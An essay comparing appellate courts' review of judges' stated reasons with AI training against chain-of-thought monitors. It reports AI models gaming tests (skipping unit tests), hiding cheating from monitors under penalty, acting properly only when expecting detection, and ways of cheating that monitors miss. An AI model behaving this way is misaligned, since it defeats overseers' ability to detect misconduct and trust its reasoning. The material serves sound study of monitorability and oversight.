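# Appellate review of judges and training of AI models against monitors: does scrutiny of stated reasons hide or close the gap with actual grounds?

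## Two kinds of scrutiny, and how a gap between reasons and grounds is measured

Courts and AI companies both check decisions partly by reading the reasons given for them. A judge explains a ruling in a written opinion, and a higher court may read the opinion and overturn the ruling. Some AI models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and during training a second model may read that text and lower its score. A judge or a model can pass the check by deciding better, or by deciding as before and writing better reasons.

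Suppose a trial judge has to sentence a man for fraud. She disliked him on sight because of his beard, and has more or less settled on four years, though another man would have got two. She has to write an opinion, and he may appeal. As she drafts it, she may notice that nothing in the file supports four years and reduce the sentence to two. Or she may keep the four years and write at length about the seriousness of the offence.

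Suppose, too, that a company is training a model to repair software, and counts an attempt as a success if a set of automatic tests passes. The model fails to find the fault and, in its written reasoning, plans to switch the tests off. A second model flags the plan, and the attempt gets a lower score. After several thousand attempts, the model may have stopped switching the tests off, or it may switch them off as often as before but no longer mention it in its reasoning.

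Stated reasons are the reasons a judge gives in an opinion, or a model gives in its reasoning text, for a decision. Actual grounds are the factors that changed the decision, such as the beard. The reasoning gap is the difference between them.

### Appellate review

In the American federal courts, the losing side of a trial can usually appeal. U.S. Courts, the federal judiciary's website, lists the main exceptions: the government cannot appeal an acquittal, a party that settles a civil case cannot appeal, and a defendant who pleads guilty can generally appeal only the sentence. The appeal normally goes to three randomly assigned judges. They take no new evidence and hear no witnesses, but work from the record of the case. In more than 80 per cent of appeals, they decide on the lawyers' written briefs without a hearing. The side that appeals has to show that a legal error affected the outcome.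 The judges can uphold the ruling, reverse it, or send the case back for more work (a remand).

Reversals are rare. *Judging the Judiciary by the Numbers* (Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2017), a review of the empirical research, cites 2005 figures in which about 11 per cent of federal cases reach an appeal and about 15 per cent of those appeals end in reversal, so fewer than two cases in a hundred are reversed. According to the review, which was co-written by a magistrate judge, judges still care a great deal about the prospect of reversal. Researchers call the wish to avoid it reversal aversion.

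An appeals panel reviews some kinds of decisions more closely than others. A 2022 staff guide from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, sorts judges' decisions into questions of law, questions of fact and matters of discretion, each with its own standard of review.

The panel decides questions of law, such as what a statute means, afresh (*de novo*) and without deference to the trial judge, because its job includes settling the law for later cases. It rejects a finding of fact only if the finding was clearly erroneous. Georgetown Law Writing Center's *Identifying and Understanding Standards of Review* (2019) quotes the Supreme Court's 1948 test for this, which requires the panel to have a "definite and firm conviction that a mistake has been committed". If the evidence allows two readings, the trial judge's reading stands even if the panel would have preferred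 the other, because the trial judge watched the witnesses and the panel has only a transcript.

A judge has discretion when she has to balance many factors and no rule fixes their weights. The panel seldom reverses such a decision just because it disagrees with the result. It looks at how the judge got there, and it will reverse if she mistook the law, ignored a factor she had to weigh, or weighed one she should have left out. Weighing the beard is an error of the last kind. But the panel learns what the judge weighed mainly from her written reasons, so if they don't mention the beard, the panel sees no error to reverse.

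The lines between law, fact and discretion are blurred. Many issues mix law and fact, such as whether an agreed set of events meets a legal test. The Georgetown Law Writing Center advises lawyers to describe such an issue in whichever way gets the standard of review that suits their client. A trial judge writing an opinion has some of the same freedom in describing issues.

### Training against a monitor

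A language model is a very large set of numbers that turns text into probabilities for what comes next. In reinforcement learning, developers set a task, let the model try it many times and have a program score each attempt. They then adjust the numbers so that what the model wrote in high-scoring attempts becomes more likely, and what it wrote in low-scoring ones less likely. Nobody has to show the model how to do the task, but training favours anything that scores well, including methods the developers never had in mind.

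Reward hacking is when a model earns the reward without doing the intended task. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes a clear case. OpenAI gave a model partly finished programs and told it to make all the unit tests pass. Unit tests are small automatic checks on individual pieces of a program. In one attempt, the model added a few lines that made the testing software skip every test.

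The cheat was easy to spot because the model had written that it would skip the tests, and how, in its chain of thought, the text that a reasoning model writes before its answer or between its actions. OpenAI used another language model as a monitor to read the chain of thought and the actions and flag attempts to subvert the tests. The monitor was far more effective when it read both than when it read the actions alone. A person can also do this job. Reading the reasoning should help more as the amount of code grows, because a fault planted in 10,000 new lines is very hard to find by inspection.

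So far the monitor only observes. It becomes more like a court of appeal when attempts with flagged reasoning get a lower score. This penalty is a form of optimization pressure, which means any reward or penalty in training that makes some kinds of reasoning text more likely and others less likely. A model that cheats loses reward if its reasoning says so, but if its reasoning looks innocent, it gets the same full reward as it would for an honest repair.

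Researchers assess a chain of thought for faithfulness and monitorability. Faithfulness is how far the stated reasons represent the process that produced the decision. Monitorability is how well a monitor can predict some property of the model's behaviour, such as cheating, from the text. It is a weaker requirement, because a chain of thought can omit most of the process and still reveal that the model cheated.

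### Measuring the gap

Lawyers have long suspected that judges decide first and find their reasons afterwards. The classic statements of this view come from the legal realists, American lawyers of the early twentieth century who cared more about what courts did than about the rules in the books. Joseph Hutcheson, a federal trial judge in Texas, wrote in *The Judgment Intuitive* (1929) that in a hard case he went through all the material, brooded over it and waited for a hunch. The reasoning, he wrote in a gloss on the legal scholar Max Radin, "appears only in the opinion", where the judge uses it to justify the hunch to himself and to get it past his critics. He recalled a patent case in which he had followed his hunch and then wrapped it in so much legal language that both sides accepted the result. In *Law and the Modern Mind* (1930), the lawyer Jerome Frank took this as roughly true of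 all judges, arguing that judges, like other people, ordinarily start from a vague conclusion and look for premises to support it. He allowed that this search provides one check, since anyone who can find no acceptable premises will drop the conclusion and seek another, unless he is arbitrary or mad. In *Are Judges Human?* (1931), Frank repeated the book's warning that the hunch also affects how the judge reports the facts, to himself as well as to the public.

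If Frank was right about the facts, much of the hunch's influence is on the questions where higher courts defer most. Hutcheson, though, thought that good judges reached just results by hunch and ought to. A judge may therefore reach a sound decision despite a wide reasoning gap, while a model that writes down its plan to skip the tests and then skips them has misbehaved with hardly any gap.

Hutcheson's recollections are not a measure of how wide the gap is either, and asking judges does not help much. Rachlinski and Wistrich describe a 1975 study in which the psychologists Ebbesen and Konečni examined bail decisions. The judges said that they considered the charge, the defendant's record, his job, his ties to the community and the chance that he would fail to appear, and that they ignored the prosecutor's recommendation. In fact their decisions followed that recommendation almost exclusively.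 Real cases alone could not show whether the recommendation influenced the judges, because prosecutors and judges may respond to the same features of a case. Ebbesen and Konečni therefore also gave judges hypothetical cases to isolate the recommendation's effect.

The general method is to vary one factor that should not matter, hold everything else fixed, and see whether the decision changes. If it does, the factor is one of the actual grounds. The experimenter then checks whether the stated reasons mention it.

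Suppose an experimenter gives 200 judges the same fraud file, except that a photograph shows the defendant with a beard in half the files and clean-shaven in the other half, assigned at random. Of the 100 judges who see the beard, 60 choose the longer sentence, compared with 40 of the other 100. If the beard made no difference, a gap of 20 or more would appear in fewer than one in a hundred such experiments. The beard therefore very probably influenced the sentencing, and it accounts for about 20 of the 60 long sentences. Of the opinions explaining those 60 sentences, 3 mention the beard. Even if all 3 come from judges whom the beard swayed, about 17 of the roughly 20 judges it swayed left it out.

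Nobody can tell which 17. Forty judges chose the long sentence when there was no beard, so each opinion may look sensible by itself, and the gap shows only in the comparison. Twenty is also a net figure. If the beard made a few judges more lenient, it must have made more than 20 others harsher.

The same test is easier to run on a model, because developers can repeat a task hundreds of times with no memory carried over between runs. For example, they could add a remark to a multiple-choice question saying that the user favours answer B, then count how often the model's answer changes to B and how often its chain of thought mentions the remark.

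Strohmaier and de Jong (2023), in *Moral Character Judgments and Motivated Cognition in Legal Reasoning*, review experiments that vary a single fact, most of them with members of the public rather than judges. In one, Sood asked people whether a court should admit drugs that the police had found in an illegal search of a car. Some participants read that the defendant had been selling marijuana to terminally ill cancer patients, others that he had been selling heroin to high-school students. The type of drug has no bearing on whether the search was lawful, but the heroin group was readier to admit the evidence. They justified this by saying that the police would eventually have found it lawfully, which is a recognised exception to the rule excluding illegally obtained evidence. Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, also found that federal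 judges gave respectable legal reasons for decisions influenced by an irrelevant fact.

Such a gap can arise without anyone lying. Strohmaier and de Jong attribute such results to motivated reasoning, in which a preference steers how people gather and weigh evidence while they believe themselves objective. The vary-and-compare test requires no assumption about what the judge or model was trying to do, because it only compares decisions with the texts that explain them.

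### Four responses to scrutiny

Admitting the beard's influence would close the gap but invite the reversal the judge wants to avoid. She has four other options, which she may combine: correction, disguise, a shift of ground, and fewer stated reasons.

The reviewers hope for correction. The judge tries to justify a four-year sentence in writing, finds no acceptable reasons for it, and gives two years instead. This is an example of Frank's check. If this happened in the invented experiment, judges who expected an appeal would choose the long sentence about equally often with and without the beard.

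Disguise changes the stated reasons but not the decision. The beard would still add 20 long sentences per hundred, but the number of opinions that mention it would fall from 3 to none. An experiment by Sood and Darley, also in the review by Strohmaier and de Jong, comes close to isolating this effect. Participants read about a man who goes to the supermarket naked, which people in earlier tests had thought harmless but still wanted to outlaw. The experimenters told half of the participants that the law may punish only what harms others. This group wanted to outlaw the conduct exactly as much as the rest did, but reported more harm.

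AI researchers use the term "obfuscation" when disguise hides continuing misconduct. Correction and disguise can occur together. When OpenAI penalised its coding model for reasoning that a monitor flagged, the model cheated less often, but the monitor almost never caught the cheating that remained.

A judge may also shift the decision to a ground that the higher court reviews less closely. Rachlinski and Wistrich give an example from federal sentencing before 2005. A judge who wanted to go below the official range could find mitigating facts, which the appeals court would disturb only for clear error. She could reach the same sentence by holding that the sentencing guidelines had not addressed the defendant's situation, but the appeals court would review that holding more closely. Schanzenbach and Tiller found that Democratic judges who faced mostly Republican appeals panels used findings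 of fact strategically. In the beard experiment, a shift of this kind might show up as more opinions that rest on the defendant's lack of remorse, because the panel would defer on that question to the person who saw him. The equivalent for a model is to cheat in a way the monitor does not check. A monitor that reads only the chain of thought does not see the code, and one that looks for talk of skipping tests may miss a program that prints the expected answers.

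Finally, the judge can write less. *Law, Justice and Reason‐Giving* (Katz and Zamir, 2025) points out that many judicial decisions come without detailed reasons or without any. A short opinion leaves the panel little to reject, just as a short chain of thought leaves a monitor little to flag. It also makes the gap between reasons and grounds harder to measure, because a judge's failure to mention the beard means less when the opinion leaves out nearly everything else. Appeals courts may send back a discretionary ruling if the record does not show how the judge reached it, and they sometimes do the same with findings of fact. The Fifth Circuit, for example, threw out a judgment about an accident with a defective ratchet because the trial court's "scant findings" did not let it understand the decision. Training has no such remedy unless the developers build one. A monitor that penalises only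 suspicious text will pass an empty chain of thought, though a model that writes no reasoning may also solve fewer of its tasks.

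## What theory predicts: when review corrects a decision and when it changes only the reasons

Theorists usually model an appeal as a game in which a judge, two litigants and a higher court each pursue their own goals and anticipate what the others will do. In some models, review corrects the decision. In others, the decision gets worse, or stays the same but rests on a different ground. The results differ mainly because theorists assume different things about what the judge wants and what the higher court can see.

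### Appeals as a way of finding errors

The optimistic argument relies on litigants to identify mistakes. Someone who lost because the judge made a mistake has a better chance on appeal than someone who deserved to lose. If an appeal costs enough, only people with a real grievance will bring one, and the higher court doesn't have to search thousands of cases for mistakes. The economist Steven Shavell set out a formal model along these lines in 1995. If judges also dislike reversal, appeals should deter errors as well as correct them.

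Cameron and Kornhauser published two models of a three-level court system in 2005 and 2006. *Biased Judgments without Biased Judges* (Hübert, 2019) explains that a costly appeal in these models is a signal. The defendant knows whether he is liable, so his choice to pay for an appeal or accept the loss reveals to the courts some of what he knows. Under the right conditions, the system makes as few errors as possible.

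Those conditions are strict. All the judges want the correct outcome and agree on what the law is. The courts discover further facts with a fixed probability, however hard the judge works. In the 2005 model the judge suffers no penalty for being reversed, and in the 2006 model the two sides are equally well informed. The judge in either model isn't trying to protect an improper result, so she has no reason to hide her actual grounds.

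### An unbiased judge who dislikes reversal

Hübert keeps the unbiased judge but assumes that she dislikes being overturned and that one litigant has more resources than the other. Both changes are realistic. A reversal is embarrassing and means reopening the case. The plaintiff had no lawyer in about 25 per cent of the federal civil cases filed in 2016, while the defendant had none in about 3 per cent.

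At the start of the game, everyone has the same rough estimate of who should win. The judge decides how much effort to put into the case. Her effort may bring out more information, though that information can mislead. She rules, and the loser decides how much effort to put into an appeal. If the ruling contains a mistake that he can demonstrate to the higher court, working harder makes him more likely to find it.

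Fear of reversal can lead a judge to rule against the party she thinks is right. Suppose a plaintiff without a lawyer sues a large company, and the judge thinks it 55 per cent likely that he is in the right. If she wrongly ruled against the company, it would find and prove the mistake 80 per cent of the time, while the plaintiff would do so only 20 per cent of the time if she wrongly ruled against him. A ruling for the plaintiff has a 45 per cent chance of being wrong, and so a 36 per cent chance of being reversed. A ruling for the company has a 55 per cent chance of being wrong, but only an 11 per cent chance of being reversed. If she minds reversal enough, she rules for the company.

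If the judge cared only about the final outcome, she would lean towards the plaintiff instead, because a wrong ruling for the plaintiff would survive appeal in 9 per cent of cases and a wrong ruling for the company in 44 per cent. She would even favour a plaintiff with a 30 per cent chance of being right, trusting the company to get any mistake corrected on appeal. Hübert finds more generally that appeals can bias an unbiased judge, and that the bias favours the richer side if she is averse enough to being reversed. He also finds that appeals sometimes lead judges to work less hard on a case, because the litigants do part of the work of finding errors.

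Hübert's model doesn't include written reasons, but a judge who rules for the company would probably base her opinion on the evidence, which was balanced closely enough to support a respectable one. She would probably not mention that the plaintiff cannot afford a good appeal, though that tipped her decision. In this case, review creates a reasoning gap and also makes the decision worse.

### A judge who wants a particular result

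Emerson Tiller and Pablo Spiller published their theory of instrument choice in 1999 and first applied it to administrative law. It concerns judges who have policy preferences of their own. A judge can often reach the same result in several ways, which the theory calls instruments. The theory holds that she chooses among them partly by how likely each is to survive an appeal.

Schanzenbach and Tiller (2005), in *Strategic Judging Under the United States Sentencing Guidelines*, applied the theory to federal sentencing. The guidelines gave a range of months for each combination of offence level and criminal record. Suppose a judge thought the range for a drug courier was too harsh. She could find as a fact that he was a "minor" participant, which lowered the offence level by two, or a "minimal" one, which lowered it by four. The line between the two was unclear, and each level changed the minimum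 sentence by 10 to 15 per cent. The appeals court would defer to her finding, and it had no power to reverse a sentence inside a correctly calculated range.

A judge who cannot reach the sentence she wants through fact findings can depart from the sentencing range, but a departure requires a legal ruling, which appeals courts review more closely. They reversed departures based on, for example, family responsibilities or exemplary military service. Schanzenbach and Tiller therefore predicted that judges would use fact findings regardless of the appeals court's politics, but would depart more often when the appeals judges shared their party. Sentencing records largely supported these predictions.

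The theory allows for some correction. A judge can make only so many findings in one case, and when she has no more to make and does not dare to depart from the official range, the sentence stays closer to it. Until then, strict review of legal rulings mostly leads her to justify the sentence on another ground. Her opinion will describe the courier's small role, perhaps accurately, since the evidence often allows two readings. She chose that reading because she thought the range was too harsh, but she need not say so in the opinion.

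In *Judicial Fact Discretion* (2008), the economists Nicola Gennaioli and Andrei Shleifer showed that a judge may distort the facts without wanting any particular result. Suppose the law is settled for one type of accident and unsettled for a slightly different type. If she finds that the accident was of the unsettled type, she has to make a new legal ruling, which the higher court will examine afresh. If she finds that it was of the settled type, she can apply a precedent and expect deference. A judge who wants only to avoid reversal will be tempted to fit the facts to the precedent. She therefore has a motive, unrelated to hunches, to report facts in the way Frank warned about.

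An appeals court could in principle anticipate all this and trust findings of fact less. But it has only the transcript, so it can't tell honest findings from convenient ones and would have to overrule both.

### When disguise pays

The choice between correction and disguise can be put in numbers. The following figures are an illustration, not estimates of anything.

A judge values an improper result, such as the two extra years for the beard, at 10 and a proper one at 0. If the panel catches her, she loses 20, which covers both the embarrassment and the loss of the result. The panel catches her 90 per cent of the time if she gives candid reasons and 10 per cent of the time if she disguises them. She loses 3 in effort and discomfort when she writes a disguised opinion.

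Candour pays 10 − 0.9 × 20 = −8. Disguise pays 10 − 0.1 × 20 − 3 = 5. She disguises.

| Change to the example | Candid reasons | Disguised reasons | Proper decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −8 | 5 | 0 |
| Panel catches all candid reasons | −10 | 5 | 0 |
| Panel catches 40% of disguised reasons | −8 | −1 | 0 |
| Penalty rises to 80 | −62 | −1 | 0 |
| Disguise costs 9 | −8 | −1 | 0 |

If a reviewing court catches openly stated improper reasons more often, a judge who already disguises hers will not change her behaviour. She will reach the improper result only if she values it more than the effort of disguise plus the expected penalty for a disguised opinion.

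If the panel caught only 20 per cent of candid reasons, candour would give the judge a payoff of 6, and she would write openly about the beard. Once the panel catches more than 25 per cent, disguise gives her a higher payoff. Raising the rate from 20 to 90 per cent therefore removes the beard from her opinions but doesn't change the sentences she imposes.

The higher penalty works without better detection, but this result assumes that the panel never punishes a proper decision. If the panel wrongly condemns 5 per cent of proper decisions, then at a penalty of 80 a proper decision is worth −4 to the judge and disguise is worth −1, so she goes back to disguise. The penalty would now have to exceed 140 to make proper decisions her best option. Raising the penalty works only to the extent that the panel can tell a disguised opinion from an honest one.

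### Two ways to earn the same reward

A language model in training need not calculate any payoffs for a similar result to follow. Take the coding model from OpenAI's example, and let T be 1 if an attempt passes the tests and 0 if it fails. Let F be 1 if the monitor flags the chain of thought and 0 if it doesn't, and let λ be the size of the penalty. The reward R for an attempt is

R = T − λF

With λ set at 1, a cheat the model plans openly scores 0 if the monitor flags it. An honest repair and a cheat hidden behind innocent-looking text both score 1, because the formula doesn't measure whether the program works. Raising λ lowers the score only of attempts the monitor flags.

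Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, formally distinguish a true reward, which measures what the developers intended, from a misspecified reward, which favours something else. An output counts as reward hacking when its misspecified reward is higher than its true reward. An experimenter can compute both, but a developer in ordinary training often has only the misspecified one because the true one is unavailable.

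One common training method makes an attempt at a task more likely if it scores above the average of a group of attempts, and less likely if it scores below. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a hard repair: four honest failures, one honest repair, two open cheats that the monitor flags, and one cheat with clean text. The honest repair and the clean cheat score 1 and the rest score 0, so the average is 0.25. Training then makes the honest repair and the clean cheat more likely by the same amount.

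Talk of cheating becomes rarer, since both attempts that contain it scored below average. Cheating itself becomes slightly more common, because the three attempts that cheated averaged 0.33, while the five honest attempts, most of which failed, averaged only 0.2.

If all three cheats had been open, they would have averaged 0, and the same penalty would have reduced cheating. The penalty's effect therefore depends heavily on whether the model ever happens to cheat without writing about it. It also depends on how often the model can do the task honestly.

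### Which habits spread

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, give the general rule behind this arithmetic. They call any measurable property of a model's outputs a trait. For a trait that an observer can read off the output, the change in its average level over one training step is

change in trait = Cov(ω, s)

Here s is how strongly an output shows the trait, and ω is the output's probability after the step divided by its probability before. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when outputs that show the trait tend to gain probability. The formula is part of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how a trait spreads through a population under natural selection. A trait can spread without contributing anything to the reward, as long as it tends to accompany something that does. Soubki and colleagues call this hitchhiking.

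They first checked the rule on a toy system with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each. The reward depended only on an action's quality, but a separate trait was more common among good actions in some runs and among bad ones in others. The trait became more common in the first kind of run and less common in the second. When no action showed the trait, it could not change, however strong its link with quality.

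They then trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a hint about the answer, and the reward depended only on getting the answer right. When the hints in training were right at least half the time, the model learned to follow almost every wrong hint in the test questions, since agreeing with hints had often accompanied a correct answer. A habit of leaving things out of the reasoning could spread in the same way if it sometimes appears and tends to accompany high scores.

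The starting frequency of a habit therefore matters as well as its advantage. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on the training of one language model, reports that the two together predicted how behaviours changed in reinforcement learning better than starting frequency alone. The model's developers also derived a formula in which the reward rises in proportion to the spread of scores within a group of attempts. They fitted the formula to a single run, and its predictions correlated at 0.79 with the gains across 318 runs.

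Under that formula, once every attempt by the coding model is either an honest repair or a clean cheat, every attempt scores 1. Because all the scores are the same, training on this task no longer raises or lowers the share of attempts that are cheats.

The reward also doesn't distinguish between motives. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gives the example of a model that wants to raise the reward figure stored in a log file. If the model edits the file but training doesn't use the edited figure, the edit doesn't strengthen the motive. If the best it can do is pass the test cases, which raises both the logged figure and the real reward, training strengthens the motive along with the behaviour. A motive survives if it leads to behaviour that earns reward, even if it might lead to other behaviour in different circumstances.

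*Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes reward hacking from reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what will score well and acts on it. In one of its cases, a model sees that it could write the expected test results straight into the program, but refrains because it reasons that a grader would probably notice. The model behaves as intended only while it expects the grader to notice. Similarly, a judge who drops the two extra years only because the panel might object will decide properly only while she expects that scrutiny. In the worked example, she does so when the panel catches 40 per cent of disguised opinions, and would stop if the rate fell below 35 per cent.

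It is still unclear what makes reward-seeking common. *Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to argue that it becomes likelier as training tasks become more diverse, and that enough diversity can make it dominant by the end of training even if it is rare at the start. One plausible reason is that a trick such as skipping tests works in only one kind of task, while asking what the grader wants is useful in all of them. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Apollo Research with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a way to test such arguments. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures how much each training pressure contributes to the spread of a trait, and the paper reports tests of the framework on several training set-ups.

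### Aligned, orthogonal and in-conflict rewards

A penalty on reasoning text does not always lead to disguise, and *Aligned, Orthogonal or In-conflict* (Kaufmann, Lindner, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to predict when it will. The paper splits the reward into a part that depends only on the final output, such as passing the tests, and a part that depends only on the chain of thought, such as the monitor's penalty. The output reward shapes the computation the model performs, because the model has to get the answer right, while the reward on the chain of thought shapes only its wording.

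The reward for a model's output and the reward for its written reasoning conflict if reasoning that scores well cannot describe the computation needed for a high output reward. For example, if a model can pass the tests only by cheating and the monitor penalises any mention of cheating, the model cannot score well on both while describing its work honestly. Kaufmann and colleagues predict that monitorability will fall in such cases.

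The reward for a model's output and the reward for its written reasoning are orthogonal if some reasoning text scores well and also describes the model's computation accurately. For example, suppose developers reward a model for reasoning in capital letters. The model can still write, in capitals, that it is about to cheat, so this reward doesn't make cheating harder for a monitor to detect.

The rewards for the text and the output are aligned if writing text that scores well pushes the model towards computation that also improves the output. Rewarding sound steps in a derivation is an example, because a model that writes sound steps is more likely to reach the right answer. Frank's check on judges works on the same principle.

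Kaufmann and colleagues classified pairs of rewards by whether they were in conflict before any training, then tested the predictions on two tasks. In one, the model had to plant a backdoor, a hidden weakness, in a program while a monitor looked for reasoning about it. In the other, it had to track a series of coin flips and report the final state. One of the in-conflict rewards in the coin task was a length penalty, which forced the model to use abbreviations that made it unclear what it was tracking. Monitorability fell sharply under the in-conflict rewards and stayed high under the others.

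Nobody designed the length penalty to suppress talk of misconduct. But it can hide reasoning as effectively as a penalty for admitting misconduct if the task needs more steps than the model can write out without losing too much reward.

Models were also much harder to train on the in-conflict rewards. Kaufmann and colleagues think this is because language models start with a strong tendency to write out their reasoning. They suggest this may explain why some earlier experiments put pressure on the chain of thought without producing obfuscation. In the worked example, this corresponds to disguise being very difficult.

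Whether two rewards conflict depends on the task as well as the monitor. If the model can fix the program honestly, it can earn the full reward with text that is true and that the monitor doesn't penalize. If it can't, and the tests are easy to skip, the same penalty pushes it to write text that doesn't match its computation. A developer can remove the conflict without changing the monitor by making the tests impossible to skip. On this view, a court reviewing reasons should worry most about cases in which the judge badly wants a result that no acceptable reason supports.

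The framework assumes that the chain of thought is transparent to begin with and that the model does its important reasoning there. Yan and Hewitt's experiments show how much the framework depends on these assumptions. They trained three language models on three tasks with a misspecified output reward, and trained control versions with the true one. They applied no reward or penalty to the reasoning. In one task, the prompt set a word limit, but the reward went to answers that exceeded it. In another, the model had to score two equally good responses, and the reward favoured whichever came from Google's Gemini. The third rewarded programs that passed some of the tests but not all.

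By the end of training, the models hacked 87 per cent of the time on average, compared with 5 per cent for the controls. A monitor reading the chain of thought flagged only 18 per cent of the hacks. In the word-limit task, some answers were three times the limit, though the reasoning was mostly about how to stay within it.

There was no penalty to evade, so the threat of detection cannot explain these results. Yan and Hewitt propose that the models mainly reasoned about what the prompt asked for, while training changed what they produced. Writing too many words takes no planning, so the model can do it without using the chain of thought. A monitor's penalty therefore explains only part of the reasoning gap in a trained model. Measuring that part requires a comparison model trained on the same flawed reward without the penalty.

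## How judges write for the court above them: their own accounts and the rules that reward set phrases

In the worked example of the beard, the judge gained by disguising her grounds when the effort was set at 3, but not when it was set at 9. Whether disguise is worthwhile therefore depends largely on how hard it is to write a respectable opinion for a bad result. Some judges say that a wrong decision tends to prove hard to justify once they try to write the opinion. Others, and sometimes the same ones, say that they decide first and then write whatever will withstand scrutiny.

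### "It won't write"

American judges say a decision "won't write" when they cannot draft an opinion that supports it. *Writing, Cognition, and the Nature of the Judicial Function* (Oldfather, 2008) quotes an account of this by Alvin Rubin, a federal appeals judge. He and his colleagues would read the briefs, study the record and decide to affirm or reverse, then find that they could not produce an opinion for that result in acceptable professional form. Patricia Wald, who sat on the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., wrote in *The Rhetoric of Results and the Results of Rhetoric* (1995) that it was not so unusual for a judge to change the reasoning, or even the result, midway for this reason.

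Richard Posner, an appeals judge for thirty years, wrote in *Judicial Opinions and Appellate Advocacy in Federal Courts* (2013) that searching for words is a process of discovery that often produces new ideas. In an earlier article, he wrote that a writer can read his own argument as a critic would, and that reasoning which seemed sound in his head may then look half-baked.

These judges are describing Frank's check from experience. But Wald's remark covers both judges who correct a decision by changing the result and judges who keep the result and only find stronger reasoning for it. All three were also appeals judges, whom a higher court hardly ever reverses. Wald counted almost 49,000 federal appeals a year, against fewer than a hundred cases decided by the Supreme Court. Fear of reversal therefore probably didn't make their drafts fail. They had colleagues who had to sign the opinion,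 and they knew that later courts would have to follow it. A trial judge works alone, and her ruling binds few people besides the parties.

The check also works only if the judge does the writing. Posner believes most federal appeals judges now edit drafts by their law clerks, who are usually recent graduates on one-year contracts. A clerk who discovers a problem while drafting may conceal it, because raising it means admitting that he gave the judge bad advice before the vote. He is also likely to see his job as writing a brief for the side the judge voted for. Alex Kozinski, another appeals judge, argued that clerks keep judges honest by demanding good reasons. Posner replied that clerks are reluctant to argue with a much older boss who can fire them.

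Wald had similar doubts about unpublished rulings, short decisions that lawyers could not cite as precedent. In the year to September 1994, they made up 74 per cent of the federal appeals courts' decisions on the merits. Courts produced most of them within hours or days of the argument or conference, and Wald thought that writing up an already decided result so quickly did not prompt judges to reconsider it. She had seen judges who disliked a result go along with it as long as it did not become a precedent. When a bar committee applied her court's own criteria, it questioned the decision not to publish in 40 per cent of the cases it studied.

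Having to put reasons into words can make a decision worse, an effect psychologists call "verbal overshadowing". Oldfather reviews the research and is cautious about applying it to courts, but thinks the risk is greatest where a decision depends on many interrelated facts and on a judgment that is hard to articulate. Whether to believe a witness may be such a decision.

### Telling the story afterwards

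Wald says an appeals judge knows how the case will come out before starting to write, and tells a story that will convince the reader it came out right. One of her examples is the case of Joseph Steffan, a gay midshipman who challenged the Navy's rules against homosexuals. The majority, which ruled against him, described the regulations for two pages before mentioning his name. Wald's dissent drew on the same record, but opened with his outstanding performance at the Naval Academy and did not reach the regulations until more than a quarter of the way through.

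In another case, her court found that a government agency had dismissed a Foreign Service officer for his sexual orientation rather than his conduct. When the case came back, a different panel found on the same record that the agency had dismissed him for indiscreet conduct and because of secret information about him.

Wald thought that the law and the lower court's findings limit how far judges can shape the story of a case, and so limit the results they can reach. She considered deliberate misrepresentation of the record rare. But she called a decision that rests on it "review proof", because the Supreme Court does not take cases to correct factual errors and few readers can get the case file. Only a colleague on the same case is likely to expose the misrepresentation.

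Nobody can put a number on "rare" from testimony like this. Many judges would claim that nothing outside the law influences their votes. Posner thinks some of them say this for public consumption and the sincere ones are fooling themselves.

The two claims about writing are compatible because some cases allow more than one respectable result. Posner estimates that in a substantial fraction of the civil cases his court hears, a mainstream judge could write a respectable opinion for either side. Both results "write" in such a case, so the judge cannot learn from drafting which is right. Drafting can only stop her from reaching a result that has no respectable support.

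Trial judges have a more direct reason to write for the court above. One judge, whom Oldfather cites, listed "woodshed avoidance" among his reasons for writing opinions, after the old expression for being taken out and punished. This included showing an appeals court that the judge had used discretion properly. Lebovits, Curtin and Solomon (2008), in *Ethical Judicial Opinion Writing*, say both that a judge who struggles with a draft must accept that a different conclusion may be correct and that trial judges write so that their opinions survive review.

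A judge can also write the reasons badly on purpose so that a higher court will overturn the judgment. Italian lawyers call this a "suicide" judgment (*sentenza suicida*). A judge might do this after her colleagues outvoted her and left her to write up a verdict she opposed. The term is familiar enough that the Scuola Superiore della Magistratura, Italy's training school for judges, gives it a section in a paper on writing criminal judgments.

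### Believing a witness

A trial judge's decision is often safest from reversal when it rests on her opinion of a witness. Suppose a man with a beard testifies that he meant to repay the money, and the judge writes that she did not believe him. The appellate panel cannot tell from the transcript whether she doubted him because of his manner or his beard.

In *Anderson v. City of Bessemer City* (1985), the Supreme Court ruled that an appeals court had misapplied the clear-error test when it overturned a trial judge's findings. The Court held that a judge's choice between two witnesses can almost never be clear error if both tell coherent, plausible stories that no outside evidence contradicts. It added that a judge cannot protect a finding merely by calling it a matter of credibility, since documents may contradict the witness's story or the story may make no sense. The protection is therefore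 strongest when the evidence is evenly balanced, which is also when an improper ground can most easily tip the decision.

In *Anderson v. City of Bessemer City*, the Court said that the same deference applies even to findings based entirely on documents, which an appellate panel can read as well as the trial judge can. Justice Blackmun agreed with the outcome but did not join that part of the opinion.

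Posner doubts the usual argument for deferring to trial judges on credibility. He thinks tone of voice and body language are unreliable signs of lying and distract the judge from what the witness is saying. He would still defer, because the trial judge spends much more time on the case and the main job of appeals courts is to keep the law consistent. Wald reported that a trial judge's reputation also matters, because appeals judges try harder to uphold a judge they think capable, especially in close cases.

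### Findings written by the winner

*Anderson* also concerned a judge who had help with his findings. Anderson sued the city for refusing her a management job because she was a woman. According to Quimbee's summary, *Anderson v. Bessemer City*, the judge issued a brief memorandum in her favour after a two-day trial and then asked for proposed findings. The appeals court thought the way he prepared his opinion justified a closer look at the record.

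The Supreme Court shared some of this unease. It criticised judges who adopt the winning side's findings word for word, particularly when those findings state bare conclusions without citing the record. It also warned that lawyers who know they have won may exaggerate. But it held that adopted findings are still the judge's own, and that a panel may reject them only if they are clearly erroneous. Here the judge had set out the main findings himself, let the city respond to the draft and changed it considerably.

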